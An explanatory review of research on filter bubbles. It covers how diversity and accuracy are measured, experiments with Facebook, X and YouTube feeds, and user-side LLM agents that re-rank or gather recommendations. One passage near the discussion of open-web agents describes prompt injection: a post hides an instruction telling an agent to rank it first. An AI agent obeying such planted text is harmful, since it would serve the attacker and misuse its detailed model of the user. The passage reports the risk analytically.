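A score of 0.92 bits could come from a narrow recommender or a devoted football fan. Interpreting it requires a baseline, which is another list or group of people to compare it with. A random baseline shows whether a score differs from what chance would produce, but any recommender that responds to taste will look narrow beside a random list. A chronological feed of posts from the accounts a person follows is more realistic, and it separates the effect of the platform's ranking from the effect of the person's choice of accounts. For filter bubbles, the most relevant baseline is what the person would have chosen without the recommender, which nobody can observe directly.

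Researchers can estimate a recommender's effect by auditing it with bots whose behaviour they control. The audit needs a comparison with real viewing, because a person might have watched even more partisan videos unaided than a bot that follows YouTube's recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They gave each set of four bots the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one chose the top sidebar recommendation, one chose a random sidebar recommendation and one chose a random homepage recommendation. The researchers attributed the difference in partisanship between the first bot and each of the others to the person's own preference.

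This method lets researchers study rare users in detail. Histories made up mostly of far-right content were only 1.12% of the full sample, but they were 93 of the 125 that the bots followed. The baseline doesn't fully isolate the real person's own choices, because they probably found some of those next 60 videos through recommendations.

Logs of what real people saw provide a different baseline. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), by Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues, used aggregated data on 208 million US users. It compared the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds with what did appear, and then with what they engaged with. The first comparison isolates the effect of Facebook's ranking, and the second adds the user's response. Here too, the result depended on the unit, as the former Facebook researcher's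 essay points out. Segregation rose in the first comparison when the researchers counted by website, but not when they counted by individual article. Facebook's other algorithms, such as the one that suggests friends, also affect which news could appear in a feed, so their effects are already part of the baseline.

Outside researchers can collect smaller logs. Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets in the engagement-driven feeds of 806 people, and compared them with the ten latest tweets from the accounts those people followed. People may prefer the more emotional tweets from those accounts, so a more emotional engagement-driven feed would not prove that the algorithm exploited their impulses. The researchers therefore also asked people which tweets they wanted to see, and built a third feed from the answers. This feed comes closer to what people would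 choose on reflection, but it could only contain tweets that had appeared in one of the other two.

A randomised experiment uses a control group as its baseline, so it can also measure effects on people. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the experiment, including in ways nobody measured. But 76% of the participants already used the algorithmic feed, and they may go on following accounts they discovered through it. Their chronological feed would then still reflect the algorithm's past choices, so researchers can't infer the effect of switching the algorithm on from the effect of switching it off.

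### Can a user get out?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, propose a different comparison. In their view, a filter bubble is severe if a person who actively tries to leave it still sees little variety. To measure this, they had an LLM play each of 200 simulated users twice. In one run, the user deliberately watched some films outside their usual taste. In the other, the user relied on the top recommendations and their existing taste. Each run lasted eight rounds, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the users' choices as it went along. The score for each round, which they call Bubble Escape Potential, or BEP, is

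BEP = Σ categories shown to each exploring user / Σ categories shown to each passive user

and the final score is the average over all rounds. If exploring users see 12 genres each and passive users see 10, the score is 1.2. A score close to 1 means that exploring makes little difference, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a severe bubble.

The measure tests how the system responds to effort, which a single list can't show. But a system can score better while showing everyone less variety. A recommender that shows explorers 6 genres and passive users 3 scores 2.0, which is better than the system in the example above. The score may also reflect more than the recommender's response, since random recommendations scored 1.35, and a system that ignores behaviour should score about 1. The researchers made the explorers as active as possible and the passive users as inactive as possible, and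 recommendations arrived a page at a time. The explorers may have seen more categories simply because they looked at more pages.

Replacing 30% of the recommendations with random items lowered the score, and Feng and colleagues conclude that mild randomness doesn't relieve filter bubbles. The score may instead have fallen because the random items added more new categories to the passive users' narrow lists than to the explorers' broad ones. This would lower the ratio while giving passive users more variety.

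### Accuracy and its conflict with variety

A recommender also has to suggest things people want. To test this, researchers usually hide the last item each user chose and check where the system ranks it. The hit rate, HR@k, is the share of hidden items ranked in the top k. For four users whose hidden items rank 1st, 3rd, 7th and 15th, HR@10 is 3/4, or 0.75.

NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) gives higher scores to hits nearer the top of the list. With one hidden item per user, a hit at position r scores 1/log₂(r + 1). The four users score 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0, so NDCG@10 is 1.83/4, or 0.46. If a user has several hidden items, the user's score is the sum of the item scores divided by the highest possible sum.

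Researchers don't always calculate these scores the same way. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, ran the same predictions through ten software libraries. Six gave a hit rate of 0.475, but one gave 1.15 because it counted the average number of hits per user. Some studies also rank the hidden item against only 100 others instead of the whole catalogue. This makes the task easier, and *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) notes that it can make a worse model score higher than a better one.

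Accuracy tests also favour items that users had already come across. The hidden item is something the user chose from what they saw at the time, often through an earlier recommender. Recommending a book they would have loved but never saw therefore counts as a miss.

Accuracy and variety can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose each football item has a 6% chance of being the football fan's hidden item, and each other item has a 2% chance, in the two lists from the start of this section. The football-heavy list contains the hidden item 8 × 6% + 2 × 2% = 52% of the time. The even list, with two football items, contains it 2 × 6% + 8 × 2% = 28% of the time. Switching from the football-heavy list to the even one raises entropy from 0.92 to 2.32 bits but reduces the expected hit rate by almost half.

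Feng and colleagues found a similar conflict in their film data. Random recommendations had the higher escape score, 1.35, but an HR@20 of only 0.001. TiCoSeRec, which predicts the next film from the order of earlier ones, scored 1.24 with an HR@20 of 0.257, and most people would surely prefer it. *LLM-Enhanced Reranking for Complementary Product Recommendation* (2025) tested a system that re-ranks products first for diversity and then for accuracy. The accuracy step raised hit rate and NDCG by at least 5% on average but lowered entropy. For mobile phone products, however, the diversity step had already improved accuracy, so the two goals don't always conflict.

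### Which measure supports which claim?

If a user-side agent turned the football-heavy list into the even one, the rise in entropy would show only that the list covered more topics. Researchers would need labels for each item's political position to show that the list also contained more political views, and a record of what the person opened to show that they read the new items. To show that the agent changed anyone's views, they would have to survey people assigned at random to use it or not.

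## How strong is the effect on real platforms?

In the summer of 2020, the median adult Facebook user in the United States got 50.4% of their feed from people, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning. These figures come from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), which used data on all active adult users in the country, when 231 million people there used the site each month.

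These figures are based on the source of each post, not on what it said. Facebook's software scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the researchers gave each page or group the average score of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. A gardening group with mostly conservative members could therefore count as like-minded for a conservative, even if it never discussed politics. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%.

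Few American Facebook users were in anything like a sealed echo chamber. About a fifth (20.6%) got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, while 23.1% got less than a quarter from them. But a fifth of users is over 40 million people, and only a third of users got at least a quarter of their feed from sources on the other political side. Daily users had almost the same mix as everyone else.

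### How much does ranking add on Facebook?

Someone with like-minded friends will see like-minded posts under any ranking. To isolate the algorithm's contribution, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In a separate experiment over the same three months, Nyhan's team left the ranking algorithm on for 23,377 Facebook users but demoted every post from a like-minded source for half of them.

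The table shows the average feed under each condition. The chronological figures come from Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

| Facebook feed | Like-minded sources | Other side | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% |

Facebook's ranking raised the share of posts from like-minded sources by 5.6 percentage points, but it also raised the share from the other side. In both the ranked and the chronological feed, people saw about 39 posts from the other side for every 100 like-minded ones. The algorithm seems to have favoured partisan sources on both sides over moderate ones, perhaps because people react to them more. Most of the like-minded content remained in the chronological feed, although Facebook's friend and group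 suggestions may have contributed to it.

According to Wang and colleagues, Bakshy and colleagues (2015) found that Facebook users' choices and the ranking algorithm both reduced exposure to opposing political views. The study covered only people who stated their politics on the site, a small minority of users.

### X and Twitter

X's algorithmic feed can change exposure more than Facebook's did, because it adds posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. Gauthier and colleagues asked participants in their 2023 experiment to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of X's feeds. News organisations' share of posts fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3% and entertainment accounts' from 42.4% to 51.6%. Conservative posts gained more from the algorithm than liberal posts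 did.

Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the conservative share was 5.4% in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic feed. The algorithm showed them more from the other side, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a filter bubble. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose slightly, from 52.4% to 54.2%. Posts by activists were an exception, because the algorithm promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly for both groups.

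A feed can also show the other side in an unflattering way, which neither topic entropy nor the share of posts from each side would detect. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other party. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that party, and they didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) add in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that people felt angry or sad when viewing the recommended political tweets.

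### YouTube

Audits of YouTube offer little support for a strong version of critics' claim that it leads people down "rabbit holes", in which each recommended video is more extreme than the last. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these audits. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube steered right-wing accounts towards extreme content, but the increase in extremity along a chain of videos was small. Megan Brown, Jonathan Nagler and colleagues (2022) had real users log in and follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the first recommendation, for more than 20 videos. The recommendations leaned only modestly towards each user's politics, and slightly to the right for everyone.

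Hosseinmardi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion using bots that copied real people's viewing histories before following recommendations. The journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024) reported in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* that co-author Manoel Ribeiro said someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. The recommendations also quickly stopped reflecting a bot's extremist history once the bot switched to moderate videos.

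This result is compatible with Haroon's, because recommendations could become slightly more extreme along a chain and still be milder than what a committed far-right viewer would choose. Both studies examined YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, so they can't show whether critics of the earlier algorithm were right.

### Is it mostly the users' own choice?

Much evidence suggests that people seek out more partisan material than the software offers them. Robertson and colleagues (2023) found that Google Search users engaged with more partisan news than the search results showed them. In an earlier study of web browsing, Hosseinmardi's team found that people often reached political videos on YouTube through links on other websites. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) found that people who watched extremist channels tended to subscribe to them already. Summarising a study of 208 million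 Facebook users by González-Bailón and colleagues, Iyer notes that the pages people follow and the groups they join are more politically segregated than their friends are. People often join a political group because they agree with it, whereas they choose friends for many reasons.

Nyhan's experiment provides similar evidence. When Facebook demoted like-minded sources, people became more likely to react to each like-minded post they still saw, and less likely to react to each post from the other side. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that changing the algorithm can't fully counteract people's tendency to seek out information that fits their views. But selection may explain part of the change, because if Facebook demotes all like-minded posts, those that still reach the top of the feed are probably the ones the user was most likely to react to anyway.

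Users' choices are hard to credit mainly because an algorithm may have influenced them. On X, Gauthier's team found that 11.7% of people who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. When the researchers compared the two groups' chronological feeds, those of people who had used the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Chen's finding about subscriptions also does not show how the subscribers first discovered the channels.

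Paul, in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, quotes researchers who warn that even slight amplification can do damage over time across an audience as large as YouTube's. This is a fair reason to care about rare cases, but it isn't evidence that the typical user is in a bubble.

The evidence suggests that ranking has a modest effect on what users see, and that social ties and users' own choices have a larger one. How much each contributes is uncertain because past recommendations helped to form the ties.

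### Do feeds change political attitudes?

Nyhan's team reduced like-minded content by about a third, from 143 posts a day to 92 for the average participant. After the election, they surveyed participants on eight measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. None changed significantly. For seven of the eight, the estimated effect was no more than 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. An effect of that size would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The eighth estimate, for how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 and less precise. The researchers also ran 272 tests on subgroups, such as people with extreme views or especially like-minded feeds, and found no significant effects.

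The chronological feed produced much larger changes in what people did. Guess and colleagues report that people with this feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But their issue polarization, affective polarization and political knowledge didn't change significantly. A related experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut the share of news from untrustworthy sources from 6.2% to 2.5%, according to Iyer. Removing reshares had no significant effect on polarization either.

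Liu's team studied video recommendations on a copy of YouTube's interface. In three of their experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four real YouTube recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. In the "slanted" version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, and in the "balanced" version two did. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and the researchers randomly assigned moderates a first video from either side.

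The slanted menu raised the liberal share of liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of conservatives' choices by 12. Liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 points more often than if they had picked at random. In this setting, the menu influenced viewing at least as much as preference did. Preference might have mattered more if people had been better at guessing a video's politics from its thumbnail.

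Attitudes barely moved when Liu and colleagues measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), on which they could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. A shift of 0.04 equals 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question. The slanted menu significantly affected the attitudes of only two groups, both in the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage. Conservatives became 0.03 more conservative, and moderates who started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative.

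A fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole effect directly by showing 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Moderates shifted modestly towards whichever side the videos took, but increasing the extremity made no detectable difference. Participants in the first three experiments spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, and the recommendations didn't draw on anyone's viewing history, so the results can't rule out an effect of months of personalised recommendations.

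Gauthier's experiment on X is the exception to this run of null results. Of the 4,965 participants, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment. The researchers assigned some of them at random to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
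- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

An index of all the policy and news questions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Affective polarization and party identification didn't change significantly. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small for a reliable comparison with Democrats. If it did, Democrats saw more posts from the other side without moving towards it, and the people who moved were already open to conservative arguments.

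Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. Among the 3,759 people who had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment, those who moved to the chronological feed had almost the same opinions as those who didn't. Gauthier's team attribute the asymmetry to accounts people had followed while the algorithm was on, which stayed in their chronological feeds. People who had chosen the algorithmic feed before the experiment may also have differed from those who had chosen the chronological feed in ways that affected their reactions. The asymmetry persisted when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

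### Can the null results be trusted?

Nyhan's study could have detected a change in affective polarization of about 0.02 standard deviations, so lack of statistical power doesn't explain the null results on Facebook. The more serious doubts are about what the researchers changed, for how long, and what they measured.

Three months is short compared with the years that many participants had already spent on Facebook. If a feed influences whom people follow and what they believe mostly when they are new to the platform, changing it later may have little effect. Gauthier's results make this explanation more plausible. However, Nyhan's team found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook. An experiment on new users would be a better test.

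The experiments on Facebook and X also changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose feeds were ranked, as Iyer notes. If a whole country switched to chronological feeds, politicians and publishers would probably write different posts, and friends would share different things. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials rely on assumptions that social media can easily violate, especially when the question concerns society as a whole. The paper recommends combining trials with observational evidence, as researchers do in epidemiology and climate science. These limits weaken the case for treating the null results as proof that algorithms are harmless, but they don't show whether the effect on society is large or which direction it takes.

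Some attitudes may change too slowly for short studies to detect. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, survey measures of stable attitudes generally don't shift after short-term changes to a product. Gauthier's results fit this, since opinions about current events moved while feelings about the parties didn't. But slowness can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed those feelings in ten days by re-ranking hostile political posts. Demoting like-minded sources is less targeted, since it affects a gardening group as much as an angry commentator. Political posts are also a small part of most feeds.

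The chronological feed is also an awkward comparison because it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, so any effects on attitudes could have cancelled out.

### The emergency measures of 2020

The sharpest dispute is about the feed that Guess's control group saw. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm to limit misinformation about voter fraud. The original paper didn't report these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) tracked views of links to more than a thousand news outlets in a separate set of Facebook data. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election, in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

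This matters because Guess's team had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. The 24% drop that Bagchi's team measured began on 3 November, so it covers only the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency measures cut the ranked figure by 24% over those days, a rough calculation suggests that the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 68 over the whole experiment. That is still about a third less than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less.

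The calculation gives only a rough idea of the size of the problem. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Meta hasn't published the exact timing of most of the changes. A surge in election misinformation at the same time could also mean the measures had a larger effect than the 24% drop suggests.

Bagchi and colleagues suggest that the changes may have affected some of the paper's other results too. A calmer ranked feed would have made it harder to detect any harm from Facebook's usual algorithm, including harm to attitudes. This would affect Nyhan's comparison less, because both of its groups had ranked feeds during the emergency. The political scientist Kevin Munger raises the broader problem that results from one period may not apply to another, and the weeks around the 2020 election were unusual.

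Meta's involvement is another source of doubt, although the company couldn't block publication and the academic lead authors controlled the analysis. Michael Wagner, the outside academic who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected their independence. Liu's and Gauthier's teams worked without a platform's cooperation and also found little or no effect on affective polarization, which somewhat eases this doubt.

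There is fairly strong evidence that making an established user's feed somewhat less like-minded for a few months does little to reduce hostility between parties. The evidence is much weaker on years of use, or on changing everyone's feed at once. The results from X show that an algorithm can shift political opinions within weeks, at least among some users.

### Shopping and entertainment

Researchers have much less evidence from real platforms about consumer taste. Ge and colleagues (2020) compared shoppers on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace, who often followed recommendations with those who mostly ignored them. They found a tendency towards echo chambers in what people clicked on, but a weaker one in what they bought. For example, a shopper may browse increasingly similar jackets but still buy a kettle when the old one breaks.

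The shoppers chose whether to follow recommendations. People with narrow interests may have followed them more often because the recommendations suited them, so the comparison can't show that the recommender caused the narrowing. Facebook did assign users at random in its experiment with borderline videos, but it didn't test whether their tastes changed. The evidence on consumer taste gives more reason for concern about narrower browsing than about narrower purchases, and it doesn't show whether recommendations change what people like.

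## What is a user-side agent, and what access does it need?

Switching off Facebook's ranking left most of the like-minded posts in place. To have a larger effect, a user-side agent has to rank by a different goal or find posts that the platform didn't offer. How much it can do depends on what it can read and what requests it can make.

An agent may be limited to reading the list already on screen, or it may be able to send further queries to the platform, search an open stream of posts, or draw on the user's history across several services. Suppose Ana tells her agent, "Show me politics from more than one side." A video site has offered her 20 videos, six of them about politics. Five of those come from the left, and the only one from the right is in 18th place.

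### The list already on screen

On a computer, a browser extension can read a web page and rearrange it before the user sees it. Gauthier's and Milli's teams used extensions to record people's feeds, and re-ranking requires little more access than that. The platform doesn't have to cooperate, although it can break an extension by changing the page's code. iAgent (2025), an LLM agent that reorders a platform's list to follow written instructions, needs only the list and some outside information about the items.

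Ana's agent can move the right-wing video from 18th place to second, which matters if she usually watches only the first few. But it has only one right-wing video to show her, so to give her an even split it would have to hide four of the left-wing videos, leaving her with two political videos in total.

Re-ranking can also affect later lists. If Ana watches the right-wing video because it is now in second place, the site records the view and may offer her more like it. Her lists would probably change slowly, since Noordeh's simulations suggest that one user has little influence on a model built from everyone's data.

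### Further queries to the platform

Most sites recommend items in more than one place. A video page has an "up next" list, and a product page shows what other customers bought. Ana's agent could open the right-wing video's page in the background, read the list of related videos, open one of those, and repeat. It could then fill her list with videos the site has but didn't show her.

The computer scientist Ryoma Sato developed this idea from 2022 onwards under the name "user-side recommender systems". A user can't see the platform's database or other people's viewing records. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) explains that his first systems, PrivateWalk and PrivateRank, worked without this data by using the network of links between each item and the items recommended beside it. If a site builds its "up next" lists from what people watch together, these links summarise other users' behaviour,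 and anyone can read them.

PrivateWalk and PrivateRank weren't practical, because they either requested too many pages or gave worse recommendations. Sato describes Consul as the first practical version. A later system, RecCycle, avoided extra requests by saving the recommendations the platform displayed during ordinary browsing, then searching them.

Saving copies makes the agent faster and puts no extra load on the site, but it limits what the agent can find. If Ana has never opened a right-wing video, her saved lists probably contain few of them. This version needs the least from the platform, but it will probably be less useful than the others when a user's browsing has been narrow.

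All of these systems also need a label for each item. To balance Ana's videos, they would need to know which side each one takes. Some sites publish tags or view counts, but political labels are rare, and few users could build their own classifier. An LLM can often estimate the label from a title or a quick search, which is how Sato's AgentRecommender works without a ready-made list. The estimate can be wrong, since a video called "The truth about the minimum wage", for example, could come from either side.

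The platform's links can also lead mostly to similar videos. If left-wing videos link mostly to other left-wing videos, an agent that starts from one may need to follow several links, or use the site's search box, to reach anything else. Each step requires another request, and the platform can limit or refuse requests.

### An open stream of posts

On a network that publishes its posts openly, an agent can build its own candidate list. Bluesky, for example, supports custom feeds made by people outside the company. One system, Bonsai, builds feeds from a user's written description of what they want. Ana's agent could search for posts about today's tax vote, select some from each party and rank them, without starting from a platform's predictions of what she will click on. The agent can't show her posts from people who don't use that network, so if few conservatives use it, she will see a limited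 range of views however well the agent ranks the posts.

An older proposal, called middleware, would let independent companies rank posts on existing platforms. A user might choose one newspaper's ranking for politics and a charity's for health. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 article by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama as a source for the idea. It reports that middleware has largely stalled, apart from Bluesky's custom feeds, because platforms won't share their behavioural data. Platforms give competition and data-protection law as reasons. A newspaper that wanted to rank Ana's Facebook feed would have the posts but no record of what she or anyone else had liked.

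In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar suggested that LLM agents might radically change the attention economy. The 2025 paper argues that they could remove the main obstacle to middleware. Any recommender has to describe the items, describe the user and match the two. Today's systems use records of behaviour for all three tasks, whereas an LLM can read a video's transcript, ask Ana what she wants and compare her answer with the transcript. An independent service that used an LLM this way would need access to posts but not to millions of people's clicks.

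The argument works best for requests like Ana's, which she can put into words and an agent can check against a post's text. It is weaker for tastes that people can't describe. Ana would never have asked for the beekeeping talk that was recommended to her through collaborative filtering, based on Ben's history. Lazar and colleagues do cite encouraging work in which recommenders using written preference profiles performed about as well as matrix factorization, a standard form of collaborative filtering. However, large platforms now use much stronger methods.

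Finding candidates is probably the harder problem. An LLM can't read every new post on the internet, so it needs a search index to produce a shortlist, and whoever runs the index decides what the agent can find. Lazar and colleagues suggest that small models could make a rough shortlist for larger ones to refine. They add that even a single central index wouldn't need to do platforms' other jobs. This would reduce the platforms' power, but if the index's owner left out conservative magazines, Ana's agent couldn't find them.

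An agent that reads the open web also reads text written to manipulate agents. A post might contain a hidden instruction to rank it first, an attack called prompt injection. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that no LLM system was immune to such attacks when they wrote, and that a hijacked agent would have a detailed model of its user. They consider the threat serious but not clearly worse than the present situation.

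### The user's history across services

The video site has data on what Ana watches but not on what she reads elsewhere. Suppose she reads a conservative newspaper every morning and watches left-wing videos in the evening. Her viewing history alone makes her look one-sided, but an agent with access to both sources could detect that she already gets politics from more than one side. It might identify a different gap, such as direct replies to the videos' arguments or anything from outside the two main parties. Access to data from several services could correct the mistake of judging someone's information diet from only one.

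A longer history doesn't supply new items, so the agent still has to find them by one of the other routes. It also needs Ana's browsing record, her exported data or permission to use her accounts, all of which are sensitive. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 30 November 2026) reports a lawsuit over whether the Comet browser setting that controls access to browsing history works properly.

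In *Position*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) propose a design called personal agent-mediated recommendation, in which a user-side agent gathers evidence from several sources under rules that the user can inspect, change or override. In their example, the user wants a quiet dinner with vegetarian food near Shinjuku, in Tokyo, after 9pm. The agent might ask a booking site only about free tables, a local friend only about the atmosphere and a vegetarian group only about the menu. It records what it told each source, notes where the sources disagree and uses the user's feedback to decide whom to ask next time.

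Yuan and colleagues express the agent's task as choosing a policy π, a set of rules about whom to ask and what to tell them, that maximises

E[U] − λ_c C − λ_p P − λ_l L − λ_r R

E[U] is the expected usefulness of the recommendation. The other terms are subtracted from it. C is the money and queries used, P is the loss of privacy, L is the delay, and R is the risk that a source is unreliable or has something to sell. Each λ sets how much weight its term gets. For Ana's request, the agent could search a conservative magazine's archive for articles on the tax vote without revealing that most of the videos she watches come from the left. If she cares a lot about privacy, a large λ_p would make this search the better policy, even if a fuller description of her views would produce better articles.

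The formula has no term for breadth, so an agent would broaden what Ana sees only if her request or the definition of usefulness included breadth.

The researchers tested part of the design on 200 restaurant requests based on data from the review site Yelp. Each request came with ten restaurants, one of which was the right answer. The others included highly rated places that broke one of the request's conditions. They measured how often each ranking put the right restaurant in the top three. One ranking used only the platform's metadata, and the other five used the same LLM, GPT-5.4. The exposure score measures how much personal context the agent gave away, using weights the researchers chose by hand.

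| Ranking | Sources | Context shared | Right answer in top three | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Platform | n/a | 23.0% | n/a |
| LLM | Platform | n/a | 67.5% | n/a |
| LLM | All five | Full | 69.0% | 68.2 |
| LLM | Selected three | Full | 71.5% | 37.7 |
| LLM | All five | Limited | 70.5% | 14.9 |
| LLM | Selected three | Limited | 74.0% | 8.8 |

By far the largest gain came from having an LLM rank the platform's own information, partly because the metadata ranking it replaced was so poor. Random ordering would put the right restaurant in the top three 30% of the time. The metadata ranking did worse, presumably because it favoured the highly rated restaurants that broke the conditions. Consulting three selected sources and sharing less context added another 6.5 percentage points, or 13 requests out of 200. Yuan and colleagues caution that such small differences may not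 be reliable, since they didn't run statistical tests.

Limiting the context cut privacy exposure by 77% to 78% without reducing accuracy. However, the sources were simulated, and real ones might give worse answers with less information about the person.

The test doesn't show that an agent of this kind can reduce narrowing, because the agent had more evidence about the ten restaurants but couldn't add others to the list. For Ana, this would be like reading better reviews of the same 20 videos.

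### When the platform runs the controls

A platform can also let people give instructions in words. It already has the posts, the users' histories and the power to change the feed, so it avoids every problem of access. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a system of this kind at Meta. People can type or speak a request such as "fewer political reels", choose topics in a settings page, or tap a short reason for disliking a post. An LLM turns these into a written profile of the person's interests. When the profile gains a new interest, the system searches Meta's stock of posts for matching items and adds some of them to the candidate list. It removes posts that clearly conflict with the profile and ranks the rest by

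final score = α × match with the profile + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Ana can write whatever instructions she likes, but Meta sets α, the weight given to how well a post matches them. Predicted engagement gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. Suppose Ana has asked for politics from more than one side. A conservative post scores 0.9 for matching her request and 0.1 for predicted engagement, while an angry post from her own side scores 0.2 and 0.5. If α is 0.3, the angry post ranks higher, with 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.41 against 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. If α is 0.5, the conservative post ranks higher, with 0.50 against 0.35. Xu and colleagues present the engagement term as a way to protect the quality of the feed.

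Meta tested the system for several months on a random share of its adult users in the United States and Canada. Compared with the normal feed, people dismissed 1.70% fewer posts and disliked 2.74% fewer. Their consumption of new interests, a measure of whether they took up unfamiliar topics and kept following them, rose by 0.16%. These are relative changes, so 1,000 dismissals would fall to 983.

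Unlike most studies of language controls, this experiment was large and used real people. But participants could use only the one-tap reasons that an LLM wrote for each post. Because they couldn't type or speak their own requests, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if thousands of people asked for politics from more than one side. It also didn't measure the political mix of anyone's feed. New interests rose by only 0.16%, and these could be nonpolitical, such as baking or motorcycles.

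Giving people the buttons alone didn't help. In a separate comparison, people could tap the new reasons, but the new system didn't adjust their feeds in response. They tapped more often, but dismissals and dislikes didn't fall significantly. An agent therefore has to change what people see as well as collect their feedback.

The tests before launch offer some support for Lazar's argument about behavioural data. Xu and colleagues trained a small model (8 billion parameters) to match posts to profiles using labels from other LLMs. It found 75% of the matching posts. Adding feedback from real users and more LLM labels raised this to 79%. The model therefore learned most of its matching ability without records of what people clicked, although LLMs also labelled the test set. But the posts it judged came from feeds that Meta had built with such records.

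### Can a platform keep agents out?

An outside agent avoids Meta's engagement term, but a platform may block it. In the main court case, Amazon sued Perplexity over the assistant in Comet, which can search for and buy products on Amazon for its user. Amazon won an order in March 2026 that barred the assistant from Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August.

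The decision depended on who was "accessing" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to click. The Ninth Circuit concluded in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) that the user was accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal and Californian laws against computer intrusion. The court said the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). It left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

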